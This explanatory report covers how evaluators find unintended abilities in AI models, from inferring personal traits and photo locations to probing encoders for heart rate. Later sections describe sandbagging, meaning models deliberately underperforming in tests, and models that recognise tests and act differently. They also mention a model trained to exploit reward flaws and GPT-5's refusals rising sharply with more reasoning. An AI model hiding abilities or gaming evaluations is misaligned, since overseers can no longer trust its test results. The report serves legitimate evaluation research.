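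More reasoning thus improved an ability that was already strong. This doesn't show how well models would do without reasoning, because some of the questions ask for a complete reasoning process.

GPT-5 scored lower with more reasoning, falling from 0.50 at low effort to 0.10 at high effort. Sun and colleagues attribute this to greater caution, since refusals rose from 30% to 68%. Refusals account for most of the lost score at medium effort, where GPT-5 scored 0.46 overall but 0.91 on the tasks it answered. But they can't explain the whole drop at high effort, because GPT-5 still answered 32% of the tasks, and a score of 0.10 means it got only about a third of those right.

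In the everyday-video study, asking a model to think step by step raised accuracy from 32.5% to 42.9% on occupation and from 36.3% to 44.4% on location. Accuracy on income fell from 16.5% to 9.5%, but that change was not statistically significant. These scores leave out abstentions, so the gains could partly come from the model answering fewer hard cases.

MultiPriv mostly tests whether a model can read documents and match them. High scores show what could happen if someone gave a model a folder of another person's papers and photos, but not that the model could judge income from how a living room looks.

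Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026) describes a study that comes closer to everyday data. In it, 465 people let a system called Priva-See use the photos, calendars, contacts and location on their own phones to speculate about sensitive facts such as their health and political beliefs. The researchers report that its inferences were often accurate and sometimes wrong. Being right often could be unimpressive for facts that are true of most people, and a system with access to a phone's location doesn't need photos to infer where its owner lives.

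### Noticing an attribute and inferring its value

Some privacy tests check only whether a model reports that an attribute is visible. In *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models whether each of 67 attributes was present in 8,000 photos. A model that answers "present" for age group indicates that the photo shows someone whose age can be judged, but doesn't estimate that age, so the study measures something weaker than the ability to infer a personal trait.

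The three models agreed with each other most on age group, gender, hair colour, spectators and partly hidden faces. They rarely missed an attribute that human annotators had marked, but they often reported attributes that the annotators had not. For each of the five attributes, the researchers checked 50 photos where the models reported it and the annotators had not. The models were right in 70% of the photos for spectators, 64% for age group, 40% for partly hidden faces, 22% for hair colour and 18% for gender. Many of their errors involved statues, dolls and drawings of people.

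Human labels also contain mistakes, so a model that detects something the annotators overlooked is scored lower for it. Subjective attributes are an even greater problem. Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that people agreed over 90% of the time about objective attributes, such as medical information, but only 55% to 68% of the time about race, emotional state or lifestyle. For attributes like these, asking the person in the photo is better than relying on annotators.

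Tsaprazlis and colleagues asked whether an attribute can be inferred partly because models are less likely to refuse that question than a direct one about someone's health or religion. This wording could help an evaluator find out which attributes a model that often refuses can detect, but the evaluator would still need a separate test to check whether the model gets their values right.

### Where a photo was taken

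Location is easier to score than lifestyle, because a photo's coordinates give an exact answer. Researchers usually report the average distance between the guess and the true place, and the share of guesses in the right country or within a set distance. One large miss can make the average misleading. If a model locates nine photos exactly but misses the tenth by 10,000 km, its average error is 1,000 km.

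Accuracy also depends on whether the system was trained on other pictures by the same photographer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where or Who?* that 98% of the test images in OpenStreetView-5M, a large collection of street photos, came from photographers whose other pictures were in the training data. The photographer is a confounder because a system can locate such an image by recognising the camera or the photographer's habits and then guessing somewhere that person has been.

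Jiang and colleagues retrained three specialised systems, or rebuilt their collections of reference images, so that no photographer appeared in both sets. For comparison, they repeated the retraining or rebuilding with an equal number of images removed at random, so a smaller dataset can't explain the difference.

| Specialised system | Right country, shared photographers | Right country, separate photographers | Average error, shared | Average error, separate |
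|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLONK | 73% | 47% | 1,274 km | 2,913 km |
| Nearest-image matching | 70% | 42% | 1,645 km | 3,189 km |
| QuadTree classifier | 59% | 20% | 2,439 km | 5,848 km |

Two general-purpose models did better than all three once the photographers were separate. On a sample of 5,000 of these test images, Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right country for 66% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 58%. They located 24% and 17% of photos from the image-sharing site Flickr to within 1 km, respectively.

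Jiang and colleagues treat these two models as unaffected by shared photographers because the models don't use the benchmark's training images. But both collections have been online for years, so the companies may have trained the models on the same photos, which would make this assumption wrong. Unpublished photos would give a cleaner test.

Recognising the photographer is a flaw in a benchmark, but it can also threaten privacy. For 568 of the Flickr photos, the closest match was another picture by the same person, and its location was within 1 km of the correct one 78% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues used the closest picture by someone else, this fell to 5%. Posting geotagged photos may therefore make a person's later, untagged photos much easier to locate.

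Errors also vary widely between sets of photos. *Learning to Wander* (2026) reports an error of only 134 km for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest of the models it tested. In *ERGeoBench* (2026), four of five proprietary models named the right city about half the time, but none named the right street in more than 5.4% of cases. For privacy, the gap between city and street accuracy matters more than the average distance, because a stranger who knows only someone's city can rarely find their home.

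Models have outperformed volunteers at geolocation, but professional investigators are harder to beat. *GeoAgent* (2026) tested six volunteers, whose average errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 km. Even the best of them did clearly worse than GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash. In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested that claim in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* for Bellingcat, an investigative group that regularly locates photos and videos. They found big improvements but concluded that humans remain key.

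## Reading hidden abilities from a model's internal activity

Finding an attribute that a model encodes but never includes in its output requires access to the model's internal activity. Developers have this access for their own models, but outsiders have it only for models with published weights.

### Building a probe for heart rate

When a clip passes through a video encoder, each layer turns it into lists of numbers called *activations*. The simplest probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* the constant, the estimated heart rate ŷ is:

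ŷ = w · h + b

Suppose a layer produces only three numbers, 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4, the weights are 10, 4 and 5, and the constant is 70. The estimate is 70 + 2 + 6 − 2, or 76 bpm. Real layers produce hundreds of numbers for every patch of every frame.

To build the probe, an evaluator collects face videos with sensor readings and confirms that ordinary pulse software can read the heart rate from the exact frames the encoder receives. The evaluator then runs each clip through the encoder, whose own weights stay fixed (*frozen*), and stores the activations from one layer. Training chooses the probe's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

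average of (y − ŷ)² + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

Here *y* is the sensor reading, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise the training clips. The evaluator picks λ and the layer using a second group of people, and measures the final error on a third group.

A pulse is harder to probe for than age or gender because it is a rhythm. Many encoders process each frame separately, so averaging the activations over a clip would remove the pulse. A linear probe would fail even if it received the frames in order. Suppose one activation rises and falls with skin colour. A clip can start at any point in the beat, so for every clip that starts as the skin brightens, there could be another with the same heart rate that starts as it darkens and has the opposite pattern. Whatever the probe's weights are, the two clips shift its estimate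 by equal amounts in opposite directions. The average estimate is the same for every heart rate, so the probe can't distinguish them, even though a Fourier transform would find the pulse easily.

A better design uses the linear probe to estimate the pulse wave, one value per frame, then takes the heart rate from the wave's strongest frequency.

### What probes of pulse encoders have found

In *rPPG-MAE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared several frozen encoders by training a linear layer on top of each, using VIPL-HR, a dataset of 107 people with large head movements and changing light. Their own encoder had learned by filling in missing parts of spatial-temporal maps, which are images of average skin colour in which a pulse appears as stripes. It was also trained to reproduce the rise and fall of each row.

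| What the frozen encoder had trained on | Mean absolute error | RMSE | Correlation with true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face maps, by comparing images (four methods) | 8.43 to 9.27 bpm | 11.73 to 13.05 bpm | 0.04 to 0.14 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 8.92 bpm | 12.28 bpm | 0.28 |
| Face maps, by filling in missing parts | 7.83 bpm | 11.19 bpm | 0.48 |

The probes' errors are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the error from always guessing the average heart rate. If all six probes were tested on the same videos, the formula used earlier for V4V implies that the true heart rates had a standard deviation of at most 11.9 bpm. Always guessing the average would then give a mean absolute error of at most about 9.5 bpm, so none of the probes did much better than a constant guess.

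The correlations are more informative, because a constant guess can't produce one. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, a network had an error of 9.40 bpm but a correlation of only 0.05. They suspect that reasonable-looking errors can come from "accidental guesswork". Even a correlation of 0.48 is modest. With the best possible rescaling, estimates with that correlation would have an RMSE 12% lower than a constant guess. For a correlation of 0.28, it would be 4% lower.

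The ImageNet encoder is the closest of these to a model with an unintended ability, since nobody had trained it on faces or pulses for this purpose. But its input was also face maps, so the result doesn't show that the encoder could detect a pulse in ordinary video. *Vision4PPG* (2025) has a similar limitation because it adapts DINOv3, a general image encoder, to estimate heart rate from images made from contact-sensor readings, where the pulse is already obvious.

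More recent work on face video mostly retrains the encoder instead of freezing it. *Periodic-MAE* (2025) trains an encoder to reconstruct face videos, then trains it further with sensor readings as labels. Its error on PURE was 0.293 bpm when the first stage rewarded only reconstruction and 0.248 bpm when that stage also favoured a steady rhythm. Both errors were measured after the labelled training, so they are little evidence of what the encoder learned from reconstruction alone. A probe of a frozen general video encoder, tested on ordinary face videos of new people, would be much better evidence about unintended abilities, but no such test seems to have been published.

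### Recognising the person instead of the pulse

A probe can estimate heart rates well without detecting a heartbeat if clips of the same person appear in both the training and test data, because it can identify the person and output their usual rate.

Suppose people's usual heart rates have a standard deviation of 12 bpm, and each person's rate varies around their own average with a standard deviation of 5 bpm. The overall standard deviation is √(12² + 5²), or 13 bpm, so if the rates follow bell curves, always guessing the overall average gives a mean absolute error of about 10.4 bpm. A probe that recognises each person and gives their usual rate has an error of about 4 bpm. This probe would give the same estimate for a person asleep as for that person after running upstairs, even though its low error makes it look like a fairly good pulse detector.

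Cutting videos into overlapping clips makes this worse. In *rPPG-MAE*, each map covers 224 frames and starts five frames after the previous one, so neighbouring maps share 219 frames. Liu and colleagues say they divided each dataset into five parts and tested on one, but not whether they kept all of a person's videos in the same part. If they split a person's videos between parts, recognition could explain some of the correlations in the table.

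*Pulse-PPG* (Saha, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that stress detectors using wearable sensors work better in daily life after training on laboratory data from the same participants, but that this approach doesn't scale to people outside the training data.

Putting each person entirely in either the training or the test data prevents this kind of recall, but the probe can still use age or apparent fitness to make a reasonable guess about a stranger's heart rate. To rule that out, the evaluator can film each test person at rest and after exercise, and score the probe on the change in heart rate. Age and identity can't help the probe predict this change because they are the same in both clips. If someone's heart rate rises from 65 to 115 bpm and the probe's estimate rises only from 80 to 81, the probe has missed almost all of the change.

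However, people who have just exercised may also be flushed, sweaty and out of breath, and a probe that detected any of these could predict their raised heart rate without reading the pulse. Clips from the minutes after exercise would be a harder test, but breathing and flushing also subside as the heart slows, so a probe could still rely on them.

Edited videos avoid this problem for probes as they do for general models, because the evaluator can assign heart rates to the clips at random. Niu and colleagues built an editing tool that cancels the existing pulse before adding the new one, so the two rhythms don't overlap. Editing can leave slight colour noise, so the evaluator should also test the probe on unedited videos.

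### Random labels and untrained encoders

Even when the data are divided properly, a powerful probe may learn the task on its own instead of revealing what the model has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring how well the same probe can learn meaningless labels.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech. Its control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so if "dog" was labelled a verb, it was a verb in every sentence. Grammar can't help with such labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

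A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. It was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels but much better at memorising the random ones. Cutting the network to ten hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points, with 97.2% accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, a popular way to limit memorisation by randomly switching off parts of a network during training, did not reliably increase selectivity.

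For heart rate, the closest equivalent is to give each person a made-up rate and use it for all their clips. If a probe can predict the made-up rates in clips it hasn't trained on, it must be recognising people.

If an evaluator shuffles the heart-rate labels across all clips, a probe that recognises people will do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones, so it will appear selective without detecting a pulse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a model's activations encode the property being probed, but this can be wrong for heart rate when the labels are shuffled this way.

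*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether the internal state from one point in a model's written reasoning will lead to success in a later test. States from early points succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the study compares the real labels with labels shuffled only among states at the same position. The probes' AUC was higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

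An evaluator could apply the same design to people by shuffling each person's heart rates among that person's own clips. The result is easy to express with a formula from *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021):

error reduction = 1 − (error on real labels / error on shuffled labels)

The probe in the earlier example, which predicts only each person's usual heart rate, has an error of 4 bpm on the real labels. Shuffling the labels across all clips raises the error to about 10.4 bpm, so the error on the real labels appears to be a 62% reduction. Shuffling them within each person leaves the error at about 4 bpm, so the reduction is zero, as it should be for a probe that can't detect a pulse.

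Control tasks have critics, because a high score on one may reflect what the model encodes as well as the probe's ability to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. A possible explanation discussed in the paper is that the model's activations do contain information about the random labels, because they identify the word and the word determines the label. With faces, a high score on made-up heart rates would show that the activations identify people, which is a privacy problem in itself.

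Another standard control repeats the probe on an *untrained encoder*, a copy of the network with random weights. Glocker and colleagues used this control in their tests for race. If a pulse probe does equally well on the trained and untrained encoders, the result shows only that the encoder preserves the pulse signal. Someone with access to the activations could still extract the pulse, but the result is not evidence that training taught the model to detect it. If the probe did clearly better on the trained encoder, that would be evidence that training made the pulse easier to read.

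### How powerful a probe should be

A sufficiently powerful probe can recover any information that the activations still contain. If an encoder passed every pixel through unchanged, a large enough network attached to it could learn to detect the pulse by itself, so its success wouldn't show that the encoder can detect pulses. Researchers therefore often use linear probes, though a model may also store information in a form they can't detect.

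In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020 that researchers measure information relative to a stated set of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information about an attribute Y in the activations X is:

usable information = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty left by the best allowed predictor with no input, and H(Y given X) is the uncertainty left by the best allowed predictor that receives the activations. Suppose half the clips show a fast pulse and half a slow one. Without the activations, the uncertainty is one bit. If the best linear probe assigns 80% probability to the correct answer for every clip, the remaining uncertainty is −log₂ 0.8, or about 0.32 bits, so the usable information is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits.

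In standard information theory, processing a recording can never add information about the person in it, but it can increase usable information by making existing information easier to extract. For example, a linear probe can't recover a heart rate from a series of skin colours that starts at a random point in the pulse cycle, but it can once a Fourier transform has been used to measure the strength of each frequency. An encoder that had learned to do something similar would let much simpler predictors recover the heart rate than the original video would require.

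The result of a probe therefore depends on the set of predictors, so it is often useful to report results for more than one set. *Evaluating self-supervised echocardiographic representations across downstream extraction strategies for left-ventricular segmentation* (2026) uses two kinds of probe to find the outline of the heart's main pumping chamber in ultrasound images. The first is linear and works on each point of the image separately, while the second is a small nonlinear network that can also combine neighbouring points. If only the second succeeds, the information is present but not in a linear form.

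There is no single correct limit on a probe's power. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so the model may be able to use information that a linear probe misses. An evaluator worried about privacy should also consider what an attacker, who isn't limited to linear probes, could extract.

### Testing whether a model uses what it encodes

As with race in disease models, a successful probe doesn't show that the attribute affects the model's answers. A more direct test is to remove the attribute from the model's activations and check whether the model's output changes.

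Elazar and colleagues introduced a method for doing this in 2021 and called it *amnesic probing*. It starts with an ordinary linear probe, whose weights define a direction in the space of activations. If *u* is that direction, scaled to a length of 1, the researchers replace the activations *h* with:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

Suppose a layer's activations *h* are (4, 2) and *u* is (0.6, 0.8). Then *h* · *u* = 2.4 + 1.6 = 4, and subtracting 4 × (0.6, 0.8) from *h* leaves (1.6, −1.2). The probe's weighted sum is now zero, as it would be for any input. The researchers train a new probe on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than a constant guess. They then run the rest of the model as usual.

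As a control, researchers remove the same number of random directions. If that changes the output just as much, the cause is probably general damage to the model, not the loss of the attribute. High probe accuracy is a poor guide to what a model uses. In experiments on the language model BERT, Elazar and colleagues found that how easily a probe could recover a grammatical property did not predict how much removing that property affected BERT's word predictions.

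LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, erases a concept more precisely than earlier methods and uses a single formula instead of many rounds of probing. It changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that, on the data used to fit it, no linear predictor of the concept can do better than a constant guess.

These tests can be wrong in either direction. An unchanged output doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the attribute, because linear erasure can leave a nonlinear trace that later layers can use. The model may also have another copy of the information in a different layer or in the activations for a different frame.

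A changed output is not conclusive either, because erasing one attribute may also erase others correlated with it. In the Stanford X-rays, for example, a direction that predicts race may also partly predict age, because the Black patients were younger on average. If erasing it changed a model's diagnoses, the model might have been using age rather than race. Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued in 2022 that this problem is inherent in the approach, since a probe trained to predict one attribute will usually also rely on correlated features. Balancing the probe's training data by age would help, but the evaluator would need to know that age was the problem.

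Altering an attribute is a more specific test than erasing it. The evaluator pushes the activations along the heart-rate direction and asks the model for the person's pulse. Damage to the model might make its answers worse or more erratic, but it is unlikely to raise them steadily from 70 to 100 bpm as the push gets stronger. If the answers rise this way, and pushes in random directions have no such effect, the heart-rate direction influences the model's answers. The evaluator still has to show that this direction represents the pulse and not visible exertion. Edited videos are again useful here.

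### What a failed probe means

A probe may fail because the encoder has lost the signal, or because the probe was too weak, had too few training clips or was in the wrong place. Trying every layer helps, though the best layer can depend on the measure. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

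A probe's failure to detect a pulse is more informative if the evaluator knows how strong a pulse it can detect. The editor from Niu and colleagues can strengthen the pulse in a video as well as change its rate, so an evaluator could amplify the pulse step by step until the probe detects it. If the probe succeeds at twice the natural strength, its failure on ordinary clips is fairly good evidence that the encoder preserves little of the pulse in a form the probe can read. If it still fails at 50 times the natural strength, the problem is probably the probe or its position.

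The more basic limit is that every probe needs labels, so someone has to suspect an ability before they can test for it. To test whether a model can detect heart rate, they have to collect videos with sensor readings and train a probe on them. Before the study by Gichoya and colleagues, few radiologists would have thought to test whether a model could identify race from chest X-rays.

### Translating internal activity into text

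Some newer tools don't need a list of attributes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It consists of two language models. The *verbaliser* receives the activations from one point in a text and writes a description of them. The *reconstructor* tries to reproduce the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

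A reconstruction's score is the share of the activations' variance it explains, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average and 1 is perfect. The paper's tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Descriptions of a model's internal activity sometimes mention traits of the user that the model has inferred from the conversation, such as gender or occupation. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian well before it wrote any Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

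A probe for native language could have found the same thing, but only if someone had thought to build one. Such a discovery also has limits, since the model's inference about the user in this example relied on spurious cues. An evaluator can use a description that mentions a trait to decide what to test, but still needs people whose traits are known to measure accuracy.

The descriptions often contain false statements. The verbaliser may name the right general subject but invent a quotation or a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several points in a text were more likely to be true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives rates for the Opus 4.6 tool of 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Claims about personal traits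 could fall into any of these groups. For example, "the user works in healthcare" is close to a theme, while "the user is a 52-year-old nurse" is a detail.

The post also tests how much the descriptions depend on their starting point. Before the main training, the verbaliser learns from summaries written by Claude. Using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the post compares a version trained on normal summaries with one trained on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the two versions explained almost the same share of the variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but 99.3% of the second version's claims were implausible. Even in the first version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training.

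A description can therefore be false even when it allows accurate reconstruction. One possible reason is that a few correct words account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. A version that learned only from the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, still reached 0.67. The problem may be less severe for larger models, since the Opus 4.6 tool was right much more often. The plausibility scores also compare claims with the text the model received, so they don't directly measure whether a description matches what the model represents.

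Several features of the method make it unlikely to reveal a pulse. Training rewards the verbaliser for mentioning whatever explains most of the variance, and a faint colour change would explain very little. Each description also covers the activations at a single point, while a pulse is a pattern across many frames, so there might be nothing at any one point to describe unless the model had already computed a heart rate. The published tools were also trained on text, so nobody knows how well they would describe activations that come from video or sound.

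The amount of computation required is a further obstacle. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each point it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about 10,000 points. At 258 tokens per frame, a 30-second video sampled at one frame per second falls within that limit, with 7,740 tokens, but the same video at ten frames per second far exceeds it, with 77,400.

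The descriptions also depend on which layer they come from. In a test on a model the researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system, descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned those flaws as a known phenomenon. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through did not, though they often mentioned the individual habits that resulted. The researchers also warn that a model may hold some information in a form that no verbaliser can put into words.

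Other tools produce single words instead of descriptions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve the Jacobian lens, which applies one linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model is representing. In their preliminary tests, the new version was better than earlier ones at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. A linear map takes less compute than a second language model and leaves less room for fabrication. But a word such as "elderly" in the readout might refer to the speaker, someone the speaker mentioned, or the topic.

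In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Tools that translate activations into text already underlie some of Anthropic's production monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Those monitors look for misbehaviour, and a false alarm can prompt a closer look at what the model did. A false claim that a model has inferred someone's illness is harder to check, because the evaluator needs to know both what the model represents and whether the person is ill.

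## Testing before release for abilities nobody has listed

Every method described so far requires someone to suspect an ability before testing for it, except the tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, which are still unreliable. A developer who wants to find unexpected abilities before release therefore needs a longer list of abilities to test for.

### Finding things to test

An evaluator can build the list by starting from physics instead of personal traits. For each kind of input a model accepts, the evaluator asks what the camera or microphone physically records, what in a person's body or surroundings could alter that recording, and what must survive preprocessing for the model to detect the change. The list might begin like this.

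| Channel | What varies | Possible inference | What the model must receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face video | Skin colour | Heart rate | More than six frames a second |
| Face video | Movement of the shoulders and head | Breathing rate | About one frame a second |
| Face video | Screen light on the face | Application in use | Colour changes between frames |
| Speech | Pitch, hoarseness, breath sounds | Age, illness | The sound, not a transcript |
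| Photo | Signs, skyline, camera characteristics | Home location | Fine detail |
| Chest X-ray | Unknown | Race | Even a small image |

A model that samples video at one frame a second is more likely to have an unintended ability to estimate breathing rate than heart rate. That sampling rate is too slow to capture a pulse but fast enough to capture quiet breathing, since adults at rest usually take only 12 to 20 breaths a minute.

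Products already on sale can suggest further entries. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) describes wearables for workers that measure heart rate variability, breathing rate and the skin's electrical conductance as signs of emotion. If employers pay for such devices, some will probably ask a chatbot to do the same with a video call.

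An inventory of signals misses cues that nobody can explain, such as those that reveal race in X-rays before Gichoya and colleagues' study. Listing signals one at a time also misses inferences that combine many weak cues.

Experts who explore a model freely, as OpenAI's red teamers did with GPT-4o, can follow up an odd answer at once. But they recognise an ability only if they can tell the answer is right. If a model gave a tester's heart rate as 74 bpm, she would need a sensor to check it and many more readings to rule out a lucky guess.

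In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), Lu, Hu and Clune replaced the human explorer with a language model they call the *scientist*. The scientist takes a sample of earlier tasks, generates a new kind of task and writes code to set and score it. It discards tasks too similar to existing ones. The model under test then attempts each remaining task several times, and the system records consistent success as an ability and consistent failure as a weakness.

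With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at a cost of about $0.10 per task. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers could not find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automated scores, though less often on very difficult tasks, and the automated scores were slightly too high.

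The search was far from complete, since about a fifth of the scientist's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds. The results also depend heavily on which model proposes the tasks. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the scientist and GPT-4o remained the model under test, the search found 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, many of them more abstract.

It would also have missed every signal in the table above, because it covered only text. Lu and colleagues suggest extending it to other kinds of input, but a scientist model can't film people and measure their heart rates, and an automated judge can't tell from the answer alone whether "74 bpm" is correct. The scientist model could still propose traits to test and match them with existing datasets that contain the right labels.

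Evaluators could screen for many traits at once instead of guessing which ones matter. Suppose a health study has filmed 1,000 people, who agree to this use, and recorded 200 facts about each. An evaluator could ask the model about all 200 facts and look for any on which it does better than giving the same answer for everyone. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a model with no ability would pass on about 10 facts by chance, so the evaluator would have to repeat the promising tests on new people. This approach could reveal an ability to infer a trait that has no known physical cue, but only if the study recorded that trait.

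### Hidden abilities and password-locked models

A model may have an ability without showing it when asked. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it performs the task well with the prompt it is given, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. In their example, telling a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary supplies the ability itself. For heart rate, an evaluator could reasonably ask a model to compare skin colour across frames. If the prompt listed the average green value of every frame, the evaluator would already have done much of the measurement.

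Evaluators can't try every reasonable prompt, so they also train the model on examples of the task. To test how well this works, Greenblatt and colleagues needed models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't, then tried to restore full performance without the password.

The hidden abilities included writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For tasks with long answers, training on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

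A heart rate, like a multiple-choice answer, conveys far less information than a page of code. Picking one of four letters conveys at most 2 bits, and picking a heart rate between 40 and 180 in steps of five conveys at most 4.9 bits (log₂ 29). An evaluator who sees no improvement after a handful of examples should therefore continue with several hundred.

Restoring one ability often restored others. Training on problems from one locked subject usually improved answers in other locked subjects, even when each subject had its own password. Training on a subject that the researchers had not locked helped much less.

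Poor examples limited what training could recover. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, performance often stayed well below the hidden level however many examples they added. Rewarding correct answers instead of supplying examples recovered most of the coding ability but worked less well for mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Correct answers are easier to get for heart rate, because a sensor can supply them even though no person could work them out from the video.

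The number of examples needed also depended on how the ability was hidden. In an experiment with very small models, those that learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as those that learned it later.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which one team hid abilities in models and another tried to find them. The first team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Two were *sandbagging*, which means performing below their real ability in tests. The other three were not sandbagging but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours of work without being allowed to train the models, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It had wrongly labeled all three of the models with distracting habits as sandbagging.

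With another 80 hours and permission to train, the team classified two of the five models correctly. Training on one correct example of the test task restored full performance in both sandbagging models, so training worked better than this score suggests. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging. Training on tasks where the models were not sandbagging failed, much as it had for Greenblatt and colleagues. Training the models not to refuse also failed.

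An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do, rather than whether it was hiding an ability, should therefore train it on the exact task. Taylor and colleagues recommend this to developers as a short-term measure. Recent models can often recognise a test and may behave differently during it, which is another reason not to rely on prompting alone.

These results may be too optimistic for incidental signals. In both studies, the models had already learned to express their hidden abilities in words. A video model might encode a pulse without having learned to connect it with a number, so it could need many more examples. Both research teams also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models whose abilities are hidden for other reasons.

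### Whether training reveals an ability or creates it

If a model can read a pulse after training on 10,000 labelled videos, it may have learned to do so from those videos, since even a network with 8,500 parameters can learn the task in 40 seconds. Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models had the hidden abilities because the password brought them out. Without such a check, they note, it may be unclear whether training revealed an ability or created it.

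A *control model* can help. This is a model that lacks whatever might have produced the ability, such as an earlier version from before video training or a copy whose video encoder has random weights. The evaluator gives it exactly the same training as the model under test. The following errors are invented, and always guessing the same heart rate would be off by 12 bpm.

| Labelled videos used in training | Model under test | Control model |
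|---|---|---|
| None | 12 bpm | 12 bpm |
| 16 | 11 bpm | 12 bpm |
| 256 | 6 bpm | 11 bpm |
| 10,000 | 3 bpm | 3 bpm |

The model under test is far ahead after 256 videos, so its earlier training must have given it something useful, but the two models are equal after 10,000. An evaluator who ran only the largest experiment could not have told whether the ability was new.

Even a clear lead doesn't prove that the model could already read a pulse. It may only have been better at following a patch of skin from frame to frame, which would make the pulse quicker to learn. A control with a random encoder makes this problem worse, because it has no visual skills and can't even find a face. An earlier version of the model is a fairer comparison, but usually only the developer has one.

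The evaluator should also train a copy of the model on the same videos with the heart rates shuffled among them. This copy can learn the answer format and the typical heart rate but not how to read a pulse from a video, so its improvement shows how much those two things contribute.

Which result matters more depends on who can train the model. If the weights are public, anyone with labelled videos can add the ability, and the error after training on 10,000 videos is a fair estimate of what a determined user could achieve. If customers can only write prompts, the result without extra training is more relevant.

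### A complete test for heart rate

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new multimodal model can read heart rates from video. The developer recruits 120 adults, with 40 each in light, medium and dark skin-tone groups, and measures their skin tone with an instrument during filming. All of them consent to this use of their health data. The developer never publishes the videos, so other companies can't train models on them.

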